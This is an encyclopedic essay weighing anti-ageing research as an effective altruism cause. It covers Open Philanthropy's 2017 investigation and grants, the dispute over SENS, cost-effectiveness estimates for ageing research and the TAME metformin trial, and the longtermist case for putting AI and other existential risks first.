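# Anti-ageing research as an effective altruism cause, weighed against AI risk

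## Background: ageing as a cause, and Open Philanthropy's investigation

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. Its members compare whole causes before they compare charities, and they usually judge each cause by its scale, neglectedness and tractability. Scale is the amount of harm the problem does, neglectedness is how little money and work already go into it, and tractability is how much of it a further dollar would solve. A cause can be very large and still be a poor choice if it already has plenty of funders or nobody knows what to do next.

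Ageing research studies the biological processes that make bodies decline with age, rather than any single age-related disease such as cancer or heart disease. Its advocates first point to the scale of the problem, attributing about 100,000 deaths a day, roughly two thirds of all deaths, to age-related causes. That count includes deaths such as a fatal heart attack at 80, so it measures how many deaths better control of ageing could in principle postpone, not how many any actual project will.

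Health economists use two units to value postponed deaths. A QALY (quality-adjusted life year) is a year of life in full health gained, and a DALY (disability-adjusted life year) is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Many advocates expect most of the QALYs from anti-ageing research to come from longevity escape velocity (LEV), the rate of medical progress at which a person's remaining life expectancy stops shrinking as years pass. Without medical progress, someone with 20 expected years left would have about 19 a year later. If new treatments add back the lost year, the person still has 20. If this keeps happening, the person has no expected date of death from ageing, but could still die from an accident or infection.

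How ageing ranks as a cause depends on moral views as much as on units. Longtermists, who see effects on the far future as a main moral priority, tend to put existential risk first, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. On a person-affecting view, an act is better only if it is better for particular people, usually those who already exist. Ageing ranks much higher on this view because it threatens nearly everyone now alive.

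### The 2017 investigation

Later arguments on both sides respond to Open Philanthropy's *Mechanisms of Aging* (2017). Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder now called Coefficient Giving, classed this as a "medium investigation", a fairly brief look that helps it decide what to study further. Two science advisors, Chris Somerville and Heather Youngs, did most of the work. Both are biochemists and generalists who had no background in ageing research. It was their main task for about six weeks, during which they reviewed the literature, talked to several people in the field and wrote internal memos. Nick Beckstead, a programme officer, drafted the public report. A colleague, Claire Zabel, checked as many claims as she could on a randomly chosen page of the advisors' work, and the staff concluded that any inaccuracies were minor.

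The advisors had to divide the field into subfields, look for promising projects that nobody was pursuing, and help estimate how much success would extend healthy life. The literature did not cover that last question, so the estimates are guesses, and Open Philanthropy labelled them as such. The advisors set aside science relevant mainly to one disease but kept methods that could apply to many diseases. They identified four objectives.

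- Prevent epigenetic errors from building up, or restore a younger epigenetic state. Epigenetic marks affect which genes a cell uses without changing the genes themselves. Their pattern tracks age closely, and an "older" pattern in the blood predicts earlier death even after researchers adjust for age and known risk factors. In one experiment on mice with a premature-ageing disease, scientists switched on, in short cycles, the four factors that turn mature cells back into stem cells. The mice lived longer and many symptoms eased. The treatment did not cure them, however, and it had major side effects. Youngs added that this disease may be a poor model of normal ageing.
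- Deal with senescent cells, which have stopped dividing but do not die, and which contribute to damaging inflammation. Scientists bred mice in which a drug would kill cells that express a gene typical of senescence, and gave the drug twice a week from 12 months of age. Median lifespan rose by 27% in one group and 24% in another. The first group ate a fattier diet that itself shortens life, but the second ate standard food, so the benefit does not hang on the diet. The advisors thought this an easier target than a tumour, because killing a moderate fraction of the cells might already help.
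- Reverse the exhaustion of stem cells, which replace damaged tissue less and less well as people age. Doctors might one day reactivate them, remove whatever inhibits them, or transplant fresh ones. The advisors regarded all of these as long-term possibilities.
- Learn to repair or replace tissues and organs with induced pluripotent stem cells, which are adult cells that scientists have returned to a state from which they can develop into many kinds of tissue. The advisors considered this less basic than the other objectives but fast-moving and broadly useful.

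Some staff expected success in one or two of these areas to add several years of healthy life, and others expected more. They thought a gain of several years was plausible within 10 to 20 years (2027 to 2037) in the quickest areas, such as senescent cells. Larger gains would probably need decades of progress in other parts of biology first.

That expectation shaped their view of where money should go. Researchers could not reliably deliver a drug to one chosen type of cell, measure and control a cell's epigenetic state, or steer the development of stem cells, and this held back several of the objectives at once. Open Philanthropy therefore leaned towards basic research and tool-building over work labelled as ageing research. Its staff imagined a funder 30 years earlier who wanted to understand and slow ageing. With hindsight, they argued, that funder should have put a large share of the money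 into gene sequencing, microscopy and the cell biology that led to epigenetics and stem cells, since many of today's questions about lifespan could not have arisen at the time.

If this is right, it weakens the case for ageing as a separate cause. A donor who accepts everything the advocates say about scale may still do best by funding tools that all biologists use. But the preference was an intuition about the long run, and the staff had no strong opinion on whether the long-term work was more cost-effective than the nearer targets. The advisors also found ageing projects without funders. One concerned heterochronic parabiosis, in which researchers join the circulatory systems of an old and a young mouse, after which the old mouse's tissues regenerate better and the young mouse's regenerate worse. Academics could have done much of the follow-up work at any point in the previous ten years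 but had not, perhaps because it seemed provocative.

How neglected the field was depends on which spending one counts. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, reported spending $2.7 billion a year on ageing. The 2015 budget request labelled only $177 million as "aging biology", about a fifteenth of that. People in the field told the investigators that most NIH money went to the symptoms of recognised diseases rather than to underlying mechanisms. The investigators found this plausible but could not confirm it. They also knew of foundations and nonprofits that spent about $80 million a year in total, though this probably underestimates philanthropy in the area. Companies they knew of had about $1 billion in investment, half of it in Calico.

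### Moderate extension and the forecast for 2067

Open Philanthropy based its case on helping more people reach, in good health, the ages that some people reach now, a more modest goal than ending ageing, which many advocates want. Its staff saw no promising line of life science research that would make lifespans indefinite within a few decades, unless science as a whole sped up to a historically exceptional degree. Some staff thought digital emulation that preserved a person's identity was a more likely route to an indefinite life than biology, but others doubted this.

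They were also unsure that indefinite life would be good. Their default view was that death and impairment from normal ageing are bad, but they worried about the entrenchment of power and culture. The report does not go into detail, but the usual worry is that dictators, owners of great fortunes and people with old prejudices now lose their influence partly because they die, and that a society without ageing would lose this source of change. Staff disagreed about how much weight the worry deserved, and they did not pursue it further because it barely applies to moderate life extension.

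Beckstead expressed the scepticism about radical extension as a forecast. He gave a probability of at least 93% that, by 1 January 2067, there will be no collection of medical interventions that conventional medical wisdom regards as proven to add at least 25 years to the average lifespan of adults who are healthy apart from normal ageing. The forecast excludes diet, exercise, lifestyle and existing interventions for healthy people, such as current vaccines. It is void if other innovations, such as transformative AI, cause a historically exceptional increase in the rate of scientific progress.

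Beckstead's forecast could turn out right even if a treatment that works exists in 2060, because proving a 25-year gain in average lifespan might take decades of follow-up. The forecast also isn't evidence against gains of five or ten years, which were the ones Open Philanthropy had in mind. The six weeks of research had little influence on the forecast. Staff already thought radical extension would be very hard, and they wrote that the investigation fitted this view without strongly affecting it. The report therefore gives readers who start from a different prior little reason to change their minds.

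### The grants

The investigation did lead to grants, though to only two research groups.

- In August 2017, a month before the report came out, Open Philanthropy recommended $5 million over five years for Irina Conboy's group at the University of California, Berkeley. Its advisors considered Conboy's planned work the most promising they had met in the field.
- In June 2019 Open Philanthropy added $304,000 for Conboy to run a small human trial of plasmapheresis, a procedure similar to dialysis that removes harmful antibodies from blood plasma.
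- In January 2023 Conboy received another $3,042,600 over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *University of California, Berkeley — Aging Research (Irina Conboy) (2023)*. This money pays for tools to trace how tissues in mice change with age, and how they change again when researchers dilute the blood.
- Open Philanthropy also gave $2,368,300 over three years to Steve Horvath at the University of California, Los Angeles, an award that Open Philanthropy's *University of California, Los Angeles — Epigenetic Clock Research (Steve Horvath)* dates to April 2019. Horvath had devised the "epigenetic clock", an algorithm that predicts age from marks at several hundred sites in the genome. The grant was for finding out why it works, partly by altering genes in mice to see whether the clock runs faster or slower and whether the animals' ageing follows.

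The last experiment matters a good deal for the field because the clock is a target for treatment if it reflects a cause of ageing, but resetting it achieves nothing if it merely records ageing.

The four grants total about $10.7 million, and the one from January 2023 appears to be the last. The science programme they belonged to has given over $550 million since 2016, according to Coefficient Giving's *Science and Global Health R&D*, so ageing received roughly 2% of it. Somerville and Youngs are still programme directors there. The fund lists among its priorities tuberculosis, malaria and rheumatic heart disease, which mainly affect the world's poorest people, and high-risk "transformational" science, but it does not list ageing. A similar proposal could still fit these priorities, because the Conboy and Horvath grants were made under transformative basic science.

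Recent initiatives fit the same pattern. In May 2026 the funder launched a multi-donor fund for vaccines against Strep A, the bacterium behind rheumatic heart disease (Coefficient Giving, *Open Call*). Another call for proposals offered $10–30 million for work to make advances in AI improve health and wellbeing, especially in low- and middle-income countries (Arizona State University, *Funding Opportunity*, 2026). It was not for new AI tools aimed at specific health outcomes. The 2017 report remains online as Coefficient Giving's *Mechanisms of Aging*, with an editor's note that some of the content may be outdated.

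### The dispute over SENS

None of the money went to the SENS Research Foundation, which many advocates would have put first. The foundation pursues Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey's programme of repairing the damage of ageing. De Grey proposes a class of repair for each of seven kinds of damage: loss of cells, cells that resist death, cells that multiply too much, waste inside cells, waste outside them, stiffening of tissue, and defects in mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy. The approach is attractive because engineers can repair damage without fully understanding the metabolism that produced it, and because repair could make an old body younger, whereas a drug that slows ageing can at best delay decline.

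Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, discussed the programme with de Grey on the GiveWell mailing list in October 2012 (2012). Karnofsky had circulated notes on biomedical research after a long conversation with Dario Amodei, an informal adviser who was then a biology postdoc at Stanford and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. A subscriber, Vipul Naik, asked why the notes left out longevity research, and suggested SENS. Karnofsky replied that the world might well be underinvesting in ageing, but that this gave a small funder no clear direction. He said that the best basic biology isn't aimed at a particular condition, and that he knew of no promising discoveries about ageing that were waiting to be developed into treatments.

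De Grey then joined in, arguing mainly from expected value. He said that bringing the defeat of ageing forward by even a few years would do so much good that a tiny chance of success would justify the cost. Karnofsky asked how SENS's work differed from that of the National Institute on Aging, the part of the NIH that studies ageing, whose biology division had about $175 million a year. De Grey answered that very little of that money went into turning discoveries into treatments, because academics needed quick publishable results and specialist reviewers marked down proposals that crossed disciplines. He also said that every critic of SENS had misunderstood either his proposal or the experiments behind it.

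Karnofsky agreed that a treatment to delay or reverse ageing would be enormously valuable, but he doubted the rest of the argument. He wrote that academia has talented people who often find ways to pursue promising work, and that although Amodei criticised academic incentives, he had not seemed to think they left specific, outstanding research programmes unfunded. But Karnofsky also admitted on the GiveWell mailing list that he could not easily judge the technical merits without more expertise, and said he would wait to see what Amodei thought. The discussion seems to have ended there. Karnofsky's position was reasonable for a generalist, but it did not settle the scientific question, because he had deferred to the judgement of academic biologists in general, and de Grey's complaint was that their incentives distort that judgement.

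By 2017 Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, had its own scientists. In a footnote, it compared SENS's seven kinds of damage with its own four objectives and found that two were closely related, but that the lists otherwise differed in focus. It also noted that, unlike SENS, it did not claim that progress on its topics might be enough to make ageing negligible in humans.

Emanuele Ascani, an effective altruist who had spent a year on a framework for evaluating ageing research, took this as a dismissal and replied that it misread the plan. On the first point, he argued that the footnote presents a map of the whole problem as if it were a list of projects to fund. The seven kinds of damage match, almost item for item, the "hallmarks of aging" in a 2013 review by Carlos López-Otín and colleagues. Open Philanthropy drew on the same review, and its four objectives, together with the themes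 it covered only briefly, make up much the same map. On the second point, he said the seven SENS repairs are expected to carry people past the present maximum lifespan, not to make ageing negligible on their own. Medicine could use the extra time to deal with whatever new damage appears at 130 or 150, which is the idea behind LEV.

Ascani's argument is stronger on the first point, but the second is less clear. "Negligible senescence" is in the programme's name, and de Grey had told Karnofsky that SENS was a plan to reach "the defeat of aging", so Open Philanthropy's reading was natural. Even Ascani's more careful version of the goal goes far beyond the several years that Somerville and Youngs considered. The overlap with the hallmarks also proves less than Ascani wanted, because biologists can agree on what goes wrong with age, and look for drug targets among those problems, without believing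 that anyone will repair all of them in time to matter for people now living.

The two sides were closer in practice than their quarrel suggests. Ascani approved of the grants to Conboy and Horvath, and the SENS Research Foundation had itself once funded Conboy. The two sides disagreed about how to choose what to fund. If LEV requires repairs for all seven kinds of damage, it cannot begin until the last repair arrives, and funding that speeds up only the others does not bring it forward. The foundation therefore looks for the hardest and most neglected problems, such as moving mitochondrial genes into the cell nucleus, where they are better protected. A funder who hopes for moderate life extension does not face this bottleneck. Clearing senescent cells might add healthy years even if nobody ever learns to repair mitochondrial damage, so it makes sense for that funder to back whatever offers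 the most health per dollar.

Each rule follows from its goal, so the choice between them depends on whether full repair is realistic. Ascani's evidence was that all seven categories already had at least a proof of concept, in some cases only in cells in a dish. Open Philanthropy's staff had looked at similar results and guessed that radical life extension would take many more such successes, including several in areas that might be on neither list.

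## The case that ageing research is cost-effective, and its sceptics

Open Philanthropy's staff guessed how many healthy years a success might add but did not estimate what a donated dollar would buy. Other effective altruists have tried to estimate this, and their results differ by factors of thousands. Much of the difference comes from one input, the speed-up, or how much earlier a result arrives because of a donation.

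The largest estimate in these discussions, which leaves out the speed-up, comes from the economist Andrew Scott and two colleagues. In 2021 they used US data and what people would pay for longer, healthier lives to calculate that slowing ageing enough to add one year to life expectancy would be worth $38 trillion, and ten years $367 trillion. These figures are the value of success, so a donor also needs to know the cost and the odds. A $1 billion programme with a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding one year to life expectancy has an expected value of $38 billion. At 1 in 100,000, the expected value is $380 million, less than the programme costs. Even a programme worth more than it costs may not be the best use of the money, because a donor who values a healthy year at $100,000 and can buy one with mosquito nets for $250 already gets 400 times the money back in value.

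### A ten-year delay, priced per DALY

Sarah Constantin, who ran a nonprofit that tests anti-ageing treatments, put a cost on the research in Hourglass Magazine (2018). Constantin borrowed a formula from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, for problems that might turn out to be either fairly easy or extremely hard:

benefit per dollar = pB / (z log(y/z))

B is the yearly benefit if the research succeeds, z is current spending, and p is the probability of success by the time resources reach some higher level, y. The formula assumes that each doubling of resources is equally likely to be the one that solves the problem. An extra million dollars is a larger part of a doubling in a small field than in a big one, so extra money raises the chance of success most where little has been spent.

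For B, Constantin imagined a treatment that delays age-related disease by ten years from the age of 50, so that a 70-year-old has the disease risk of a present-day 60-year-old. Based on global statistics on disease and population, this would save 176.8 million DALYs a year, about a quarter of the total burden of age-related disease. Constantin estimated tractability, the p/log(y/z) part of the formula, at between 0.1 and 1, with a mean of 0.56.

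For z, Constantin estimated that the world spends $1.8–4.5 billion a year on ageing research and about $104 billion on research into all age-related diseases. If only ageing research counts, averting a DALY would cost about $42. If all research into age-related diseases counts, it would cost about $1,050 ($104 billion divided by 0.56 × 176.8 million).

The post concluded that ageing research was competitive with the best global health charities even on the less favourable count, but its own figures do not support this. It put malaria nets at $437.50 per DALY, well below the $1,050 for ageing research on that count. The nets figure is also miscalculated, since the post gives a cost of $1,965 for about 8 DALYs, or about $246 each. At that price, ageing research is more cost-effective than nets only if less than about a fifth of disease-specific research counts as work on ageing. The figure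 of 8 DALYs is also disputable. A reader pointed out that GiveWell had valued a child's life at about 36.5 DALYs in 2015 and 7 in 2016, then stopped using DALYs in 2017. If the $1,965 saves one child's life, the 2015 value makes nets cost $54 per DALY, close to the best figure for ageing research.

The tractability range is also generous. A value of 0.56 means a 50% chance of success by the time resources reach about 2.4 times their present level. At the bottom of the range, 0.1, the $42 figure rises to about $235.

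Constantin told a reader that the ten-year figure was a benchmark for what seemed achievable in the near term and for how large an effect would have to be to compete with work on global poverty. It did not come from either of the expert forecasts Constantin consulted. If the same money bought only a one-year delay, Constantin thought work on poverty would probably be a better use of it. Open Philanthropy's guess of "several years" from the quickest areas falls between one year and ten.

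Another reader doubted that a field defined so narrowly could deliver the full benefit. De Grey's plan includes curing cancer and needs radical advances in stem cells and genetic engineering, which are huge fields with their own funding. The respondent accepted this but noted that specialists in ageing had discovered senolytics, drugs that kill senescent cells, and that most cancer treatments do not affect ageing. Both points are fair and suggest that the right figure lies between $42 and $1,050.

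*Tentative thoughts on the SENS foundation* reports that Cotton-Barratt had earlier got about $50 from a similar calculation. It also cites a simple GiveWell estimate that past cancer research in the US cost $2,790 per year of life added. That estimate covers research that produced treatments, whereas the ageing figures are predictions about treatments that do not yet exist. The post warns that brief investigations tend to make projects look much more cost-effective than they are.

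### Counting a thousand years per life

Constantin counted only the disease that a treatment would delay, not any extra years of life, and agreed that this made the estimate low. Ascani argued in a January 2019 post that the estimate leaves out nearly all of the research's benefit, because the main effect of the research is to bring longevity escape velocity (LEV) closer.

Ascani first estimates how long people would live if ageing no longer killed them. He gives everyone a constant 1 in 1,000 risk of dying each year, roughly the present risk for someone in their twenties. The chance of surviving k more years is 0.999^k, and the sum of those chances over all future years is 0.999/0.001, or 999 years. He rounds this to 1,000 QALYs per person. About 36.5 million people a year die of age-related causes, so each year of speed-up is worth 36.5 billion QALYs, around 200 times the yearly benefit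 in Constantin's model.

New treatments would reach people gradually, but Ascani showed that slow adoption does not change this total. Suppose that treatments cover a quarter of the population in their first year, half in the second, four fifths in the third and everyone in the fourth. If they arrive a year early, then, counting from the earlier start, an extra quarter of the population has them in the first year, a quarter in the second, three tenths in the third and one fifth in the fourth. Those fractions add up to one, so the gain is one full year of deaths. Any other adoption curve gives the same answer, as long as the donation shifts the whole curve without changing its shape and the treatments eventually reach everyone. If they only reached half the world, the gain would be half as large.

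Ascani expects medicine to bring ageing under control eventually, with or without donations, so donations can only make this happen sooner. He concludes that the likely date of LEV, though much debated, does not matter to the calculation.

One commenter questioned whether a life of 1,000 years is worth more than ten times a life of 80. Most people would choose a certain 80 years over a 90% chance of dying at 20 and a 10% chance of living to 10,000, although the gamble has an expected lifespan of 1,018 years. This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 1,000 QALYs per postponed death, but the argument does not depend on it. If each postponed death were worth only 50 QALYs, a one-year speed-up would still be worth about ten times Constantin's figure.

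The same commenter observed that death from any cause takes away a person's chance of reaching LEV. If a child saved from malaria by a mosquito net has a 50% chance of reaching it, the net gains more than 500 QALYs by Ascani's method, and he accepts this result. The possibility of LEV therefore raises the value of saving almost any young person, and it favours ageing research over other causes much less than the raw totals suggest.

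### The TAME trial

Advocates have applied this reasoning in particular to TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin), a proposed trial of a cheap diabetes drug in healthy older adults. Its designers want to test whether metformin helps prevent heart disease, cancer and cognitive decline (Michigan Public, *A cheap drug may slow down aging*, 2024). They also hope to persuade the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to accept ageing as something a drug can treat.

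Alexei Turchin's *Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause* put the cost at $0.24 per life saved. Turchin assumed that radical life extension arrives in 2100, when there are 10 billion people, and that metformin and similar drugs add three years to the average life until then. Another 250 million people would then live long enough to benefit. Dividing the trial's $60 million cost by 250 million gives $0.24.

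Readers of the draft on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that Turchin had not allowed for the chance that the drug fails, although most of the evidence came from animals and observational studies. They also pointed out that the model assumed five billion people, all born in 2020, would take metformin throughout their lives, when few people take even vitamin D, and that it left out the price of the pills. At 2 cents a day, 80 years of metformin for five billion people costs about $3 trillion, or $12,000 for each of the 250 million lives. Turchin replied that patients and insurers would pay for the drug, so the trial might still be a bargain for a donor who pays only for the research that leads to that spending.

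One reader thought the estimate too optimistic by a factor of perhaps several thousand. Multiplying $0.24 by 5,000 gives $1,200, which is still less than the roughly $2,000 per life that the reader quoted for nets. The same reader warned of the optimiser's curse, in which anyone who picks the best-looking option from many uncertain estimates will tend to pick one whose estimate is too favourable because of luck or error.

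Ascani made a more careful estimate in May 2018, when the trial still needed $37.5 million of its $75 million budget. He counted the people who would otherwise die just before LEV but would live long enough to reach it with metformin.

| Input | Worst case | Average case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life that metformin adds | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that the trial detects the effect | 10% | 47% | 84% |
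| Deaths from ageing per year near LEV | 65 million | 88 million | 98 million |
| Extra share of the world taking metformin | 0.13% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| Benefit left after other new therapies | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the government does not pay | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Lives saved | about 3,500 | about 220,000 | about 840,000 |
| Cost per life saved | $10,824 | $170 | $44 |

When Ascani added the trial's effect on regulation, the average cost fell from $170 to $0.12. He reasoned that without a donation, the trial or something else with the same effect on the FDA would happen within eight years, with an equal chance in each year, making the average delay 4.5 years. He multiplied this by an 80% chance that the change would lead the NIH to spend more, or more effectively, on ageing, and got a speed-up of 3.6 years for LEV. In his average case that saves about 317 million lives, over 1,400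 times as many as the drug does, so the $0.12 estimate depends almost entirely on the 3.6 years.

The commenter who had questioned the 1,000-year lives called this speed-up "wildly implausible". Approval to treat "ageing" adds little to approval for the diseases of ageing, partly because trials that measure deaths from all causes have to be larger and because there are no good biomarkers of ageing. Other experiments had raised similar hopes of opening the way for further work, without much result. LEV also depends on fields such as stem cells and genetic engineering, which a metformin trial would not speed up. If those fields take until the second half of the century to mature, ageing researchers can use the new tools to catch up quickly, and most of a head start gained now disappears. The commenter added that AI might overtake today's biology before then. Together, these problems seemed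 to lower the estimate by "a couple orders of magnitude".

Ascani agreed with most of this and said that 3.6 years was probably a big overestimate. He still thought that a change in regulation could draw money to neglected kinds of damage where treatments might come sooner. But he wrote in his 2019 post that research on drugs like metformin is unlikely to bring LEV much closer, which removes most of the basis for the $0.12 estimate. Even if the speed-up were a hundred times smaller, at 13 days, the cost would still be only about $12 per life. If the catch-up objection is right, it weakens the estimate more than that, because little or none of the speed-up would remain.

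It is also in doubt whether metformin slows human ageing. In 2014 Bannister and colleagues reported that diabetics who started on metformin died at a slightly lower rate than matched people without diabetes, 14.4 against 15.2 per 1,000 each year. But doctors often move the sickest diabetics to other drugs, so those who stay on metformin may just be the healthier ones. *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5* calls such evidence flawed, and *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 1* gives metformin little chance of slowing human ageing, though it values the trial as a path for better drugs. Constantin similarly argued that the trial's designers chose metformin for its safety record, not because they expected it to work best. In August 2026, a review described in Aging-US's *Metformin Emerges as a Promising Candidate at the Intersection of Aging* (2026) still left future research to establish in whom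 the drug would meaningfully delay decline.

The trial is still not fully funded. In September 2019, Ascani marked his estimate as outdated after reports that a private donor had supplied the last $40 million. But by mid-2024, Fight Aging!'s *The TAME Trial for Metformin Remains Only Partially Funded* was again describing a funding gap. The Hevolution Foundation, a longevity funder, reportedly made a tentative offer to close it. In a September 2026 interview for the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, Gali Weinreb (2026) wrote that the "big trial" of Nir Barzilai, the geneticist behind TAME, was still waiting for funding.

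Ascani had given the trial a 50% chance of finding the rest of its money within four years without new donors, but it is still not fully funded after more than eight. A donor who gave in 2018 could therefore have brought the results forward by longer than he assumed. But many funders with expert advisers have had the chance to fund the trial and have not, which suggests that they expect less from the results than the advocates do.

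### What a donation speeds up

CEARCH, a group that looks for cost-effective causes, made a shallow estimate for ageing research as a whole and found it about as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. CEARCH was looking for something better, though this would be a respectable result for a speculative cause. After much deeper research, it estimated that work on high blood pressure was 30 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, and work on type 2 diabetes 50 times. It also warned that causes usually look worse the longer its staff study them.

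CEARCH's Stan Pinsent, who did most of the work, at least tried to estimate the speed-up directly. In 2020 de Grey had predicted that ten times the money would make the SENS Research Foundation's work go twice as fast. Pinsent assumed that the foundation would spend $20 million a year and fitted a curve to the prediction. With an extra $X million, a year's research produces

((X + 20) / 20)^0.301

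years' worth of progress at the normal rate, where 0.301 is the power to which one must raise 10 to get 2. An extra $10 million gives 1.5^0.301, or 1.13, so the donation buys about 0.13 of a year, or 47 days.

This calculation rests on one remark by de Grey, which Pinsent treated as optimistic because de Grey had given his career and most of his wealth to the cause. Pinsent also noted that de Grey later named talent rather than money as the main barrier. A reader raised an objection that would make the donation's effect larger, saying that the foundation had received a single windfall of about $30 million and never came close to spending $20 million a year. If it spends $5 million a year, the same formula gives 0.39 of a year for the same donation. Speeding up SENS research by 47 days would bring LEV forward by 47 days only if the foundation is working on the last advance needed to reach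 it.

Some advocates make their case without an estimate. If ageing kills 100,000 people a day, it kills slightly more than one every second. A good malaria charity might save one life for about $5,500, so giving the same amount to ageing research would do as much good if it brought success forward by one second. These advocates think a donation of that size could surely do so.

The claim that $5,500 would bring the end of ageing forward by one second implies that about $173 billion would bring it forward by a year, since a year has about 31.5 million seconds. The two sides disagree about whether it would. De Grey's prediction gives a rough way to check, if one assumes that it holds for a whole field and that ordinary funding will eventually end ageing. On Pinsent's curve, 1% more money makes research about 0.3% faster. If the relevant field is ageing research alone, at around $3 billion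 a year, $5,500 brings the end of ageing forward by about 17 seconds, well above the one-second threshold. If the field is all research on age-related disease, at $104 billion a year, the same donation gains only half a second and falls short. Later catch-up could reverse even the favourable result, since losing 95% of the head start would reduce the 17 seconds to less than one.

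## The case for putting AI risk first

Ageing research is usually compared with malaria nets because both help people who are alive now. Longtermists compare it with reducing existential risk, and most think it does far less good. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. Ending ageing sooner would mainly help people who would otherwise die shortly before treatments arrived, since later generations will get the treatments anyway. Many longtermists put AI first among existential risks because systems more capable than people might escape human control.

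Ascani valued ending ageing one year earlier at 36.5 billion QALYs. Suppose that humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 10 billion people alive at any time. Extinction would then cost 10 quadrillion years of life, and lowering its probability by 1 in 270,000 would do as much good as ending ageing a year earlier. If only people now alive count, and nearly all of them would otherwise live to see longevity escape velocity (LEV), the probability would have to fall by about 1 in 220 to do the same good. The million years are an arbitrary assumption, but under it, the choice of whether to count future people changes the required reduction by a factor of more than 1,000.

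Han and de Magalhães (2026), in *The ethics case for longevity science*, centre their argument on actual persons. This strengthens the case for ageing research over causes that benefit only future people, but less so over AI risk, because an AI catastrophe could come soon enough to kill people now alive. In practice, though, people who support AI work also tend to favour longtermism. Pedersen and Moss (2025), in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, analysed about 1,850 effective altruists' ratings of causes. Those who rated AI risk highly wanted longtermist causes to get almost twice as large a share of the movement's resources.

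Ascani argued that ageing research also does well if creating new lives counts as a good. The usual objection is that people who live longer take the place of newborns. He answered that birth rates fall as countries grow richer, so scarce resources are not what limits births, and that people with more fertile years might have more children. A commenter replied, and Ascani agreed, that counting future people may add value to ageing research but adds far more to preventing extinction. They also agreed that it favours work on animals, whose generations pass so quickly that most projects help only animals not yet born.

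He had already conceded, in the comments under his 2019 post *A general framework for evaluating aging research. Part 1*, that reducing existential risk "looks overall more promising", but added that many of the interventions to reduce it are more uncertain. This reply is weak because estimates for ageing research themselves differ by factors of thousands. Ageing researchers do get better feedback, because they can find out within a few years whether a treatment makes mice live longer, whereas nobody can observe a small fall in the probability of extinction. That should matter to a donor who wants to correct mistakes, but it does not make up for a gap of several orders of magnitude if the donor goes by expected value.

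In *Why SENS makes sense*, Ascani ranked ageing second or third after existential risk and recommended spreading donations across causes. One of his reasons was to reduce risk, but spreading donations makes a donor more likely to achieve something without increasing how much the donor achieves on average. His better reason was that a particular ageing project might do more good than the projects still unfunded in the stronger cause. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, similarly wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organisation has historically tried to make an extra dollar do about as much good in any of its funds. Ageing research could therefore merit funding once the best AI safety projects have theirs. That point does not seem to have arrived, because Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, written after August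 2026, describes a shortage of staff and founders, not of promising projects.

Turchin saw less conflict between the causes. He argued in *Fighting Aging as an Effective Altruism Cause* that both causes try to prevent death, whether of a person or a civilisation, and that people who expect long lives have more reason to worry about catastrophes they might live to see. He considered the objection that ageing research could spread dangerous biological knowledge, particularly if it uses artificial viruses to deliver gene therapy. He thought biohackers and hostile states were a larger danger, and that simple drugs such as metformin carried no such risk.

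### How ending ageing could affect the far future

The strongest longtermist case for attending to ageing rests on social change rather than lives saved. In 2020 the effective altruist Matthew Barnett argued that ending ageing would change society so deeply that longtermists should study it whether or not they expected the changes to be good. Retirement and healthcare in their current form, which he put at 22% or more of US GDP, would disappear. The economy would probably grow faster, and inequality might rise. The same people could run the largest companies for many decades without mental decline, and politicians might plan thousands of years ahead because they expected to still be alive.

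Ascani objected that donations can only hasten these changes, and that the effect of hastening them is negligible compared with the lives saved. Barnett replied with an argument from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. They argued that the effects of most present actions fade over time, unless those actions affect a period of lock-in, when values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. If such a period is coming, it could matter for a billion years whether the people who live through it still age. Barnett accepted that Ascani was right if no such period ever comes.

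The argument works only if ageing ends before lock-in. Barnett himself was very sceptical of de Grey's prediction that longevity escape velocity could arrive within 17 years, and he conceded that anyone who expects advanced AI well before a cure for ageing should concentrate on AI. A commenter with a doctorate on the ageing of the immune system suggested, as a rule of thumb, that ageing research matters more the more likely it is that humans will still be making the important decisions in 50 to 150 years.

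Even then, longtermists would need to know whether a society without ageing would lock in better or worse values. Michael St Jules argued in a comment on Barnett's post that much moral progress happens because people with wrong views die and younger people can judge those views with less attachment. He thought that people who grow up eating plant-based and cultured meat, for example, would find it easier to take animals seriously, and perhaps later sentient machines. Another reader cited research on public opinion about eight issues, which found that generational replacement explained more of the change than people changing their minds on six of them. The exceptions were gay marriage and marijuana legalisation.

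Barnett doubted that these changes amount to progress. He argued that people naturally see history as progress towards their own values, but earlier generations would have hated much of what people value now, and people now may hate what their descendants value. He also cited evidence that normal changes in the ageing brain make people more prejudiced, an effect that a cure for ageing might prevent. St Jules replied that this affects perhaps the last 20 years of a life, whereas a cure would keep alive people whose views might be hundreds of years old.

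The opinion research shows that deaths change what a society believes, but not that the change is an improvement, so it supports St Jules's argument only for readers who already like the direction of change. It also describes people whose brains age, and the immune-system specialist pointed out that nobody knows how much of older people's mental rigidity comes from ageing and how much from a lifetime of learning, which no treatment would undo. The specialist was less worried about a slowdown in science. If people will eventually discover every important technology, a moderate delay does little harm to the far future and leaves more time to prepare for the dangerous ones.

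Long-lived dictators are a more direct route to lock-in. Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, found that past dictatorships would have lasted only slightly longer, on average, if their leaders had not aged. *Against immortality*, a later post, raises the same worry about dictators. In the comments, its author called Sandberg's finding only somewhat reassuring, because the danger comes from the rare dictator who could hold a country for 1,000 years. If 2% of dictators could do that, the historical record probably includes too few cases to show it. One reader replied that longer lives would also preserve brilliant and decent people, who outnumber dictators and cooperate better. The author feared that a dictator would attack those people, and asked whether it might be safer to wait another 200 years before ending ageing.

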